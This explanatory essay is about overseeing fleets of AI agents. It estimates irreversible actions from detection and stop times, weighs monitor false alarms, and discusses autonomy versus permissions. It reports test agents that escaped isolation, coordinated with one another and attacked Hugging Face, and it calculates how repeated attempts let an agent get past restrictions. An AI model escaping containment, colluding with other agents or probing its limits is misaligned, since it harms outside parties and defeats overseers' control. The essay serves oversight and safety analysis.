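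Irreversible actions = agents × actions per hour × irreversible share × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

If an agent went wrong and took one action every 5 seconds for 45 minutes before anyone stopped it, it would take 540 actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents are irreversible. At that rate, about 4 of the 540 actions would be irreversible, or about 4,300 across 1,000 such agents.

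Most irreversible actions, such as sending a customer a confirmation email, do no harm. If one in 100 is a mistake, the 1,000 agents would make about 43 irreversible mistakes, while a single agent would make one about every 23 such periods. The harm also depends on the type of action, since 43 misdirected payments might ruin a small company, while the same number of emails would be an embarrassment.

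The 0.8% figure comes from ordinary use, and an agent that has gone wrong may behave very differently. If an agent misunderstands its task and starts deleting old files, for example, almost all of its actions could be irreversible.

The total for 1,000 agents is also only an average. Agents that share a model and instructions will tend to make the same mistake at the same time, as when Waymo's cars all needed help during the same power cut. There might be no harmful mistakes on most days and thousands on a single day.

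Short turns can account for most irreversible actions. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, with an action every 5 seconds throughout, the short turns contain about 9,000 actions and the long one 540. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, about 72 of them occur in the short turns and 4 in the long one. A company that reviewed only its longest turns would miss nearly all of them.

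### Noticing takes longer than stopping

The time to notice a problem is usually much longer than the time to stop it, and it is harder to shorten. The table gives the results for 1,000 agents that each take one action every 5 seconds, with 0.8% of actions irreversible:

| Time to notice | Time to stop | Actions | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 seconds | 7,000 | 56 |
| 10 minutes | 35 seconds | 127,000 | 1,016 |
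| 12 hours | 35 seconds | 8,647,000 | 69,176 |
| 12 hours | 10 minutes | 8,760,000 | 70,080 |

If nobody notices a problem for 12 hours, cutting the stopping time from 10 minutes to 35 seconds prevents only about 1% of the irreversible actions. Checking every morning and evening, as Asana did, can leave a problem unnoticed for 12 hours or more. That delay was tolerable for four agents rewriting tests in their own copies of the code, but it wouldn't be for 1,000 agents that could make payments.

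In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached outside their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that it involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. That averages only 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, far fewer than in the calculation above. This was enough because an attack can succeed even if thousands of its actions fail. The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to harm when only a few need to work.

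OpenAI identified the activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for about a week. METR found that many of the agents had stopped on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks.

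In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. Stopping output on a breakdown is a sensible precaution, because the failure that makes an agent dangerous might also disable the system meant to stop it.

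The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time before an alert and the time people spend checking whether it is real. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert that did not lead to the expected stop. A faster switch would not have helped unless someone had used it. Halting a model's output may also leave its earlier work running, such as a program it started or an email it scheduled.

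Automatic monitoring could help the company notice problems sooner, especially since people get worse at watching for problems as the problems become rarer. But too many false alarms would also cause delays, because someone would have to check each one. If a monitor flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, the 1,000 agents in the example would set off 12 false alarms a minute. The company would have to either let software stop agents without asking anyone, which would often interrupt useful work, or hire enough people to investigate every alarm.

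### Does more autonomy mean more risk?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, grades systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the agent writes and runs its own code without set limits. Mitchell and her colleagues argued that each step up exposes people to more risk, and that developers should not build agents at the highest level.

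They gave the example of a warning in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was false. The example is a strong argument for having a person check before an irreversible action, but a weaker one about autonomy in general, because a computer that sorted weather reports without supervision would have posed no such danger.

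The opposing view is that permissions, reversibility and monitoring matter more than how long an agent runs alone. Developers seem to be acting on this view. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* focuses on containing models, blocking harmful actions and monitoring behaviour. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, reports that in August 2026 Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all extended how long their coding agents could run unattended and added controls over what the agents could reach. Moore still thought that an agent pursuing a goal for days needs supervision, a spending limit and a record of its actions, and that the companies had released the ability to run for long periods first.

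The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Mitchell and colleagues graded control rather than hours, and their top level depends largely on permissions. The long runs support the opposing view on the narrower question of duration. The dozens of Fermat agents ran 11 times as long as the business agent, but their mistakes mostly wasted computing time. The business agent bothered strangers within a day because it had an email account.

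Run length still matters somewhat, because a persistent agent gets more chances to find a way around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then added monitoring of whole runs.

Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An agent that tries every 5 seconds has about a 5% chance of getting through in 45 minutes and an 82% chance in a day. Engineers who test the restriction for 45 minutes would probably conclude that it works, and then rely on it for day-long runs, in which it would probably fail.

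Limiting the length of each run would not solve this, because 1,000 agents make as many attempts in 45 minutes as one agent makes in a month.
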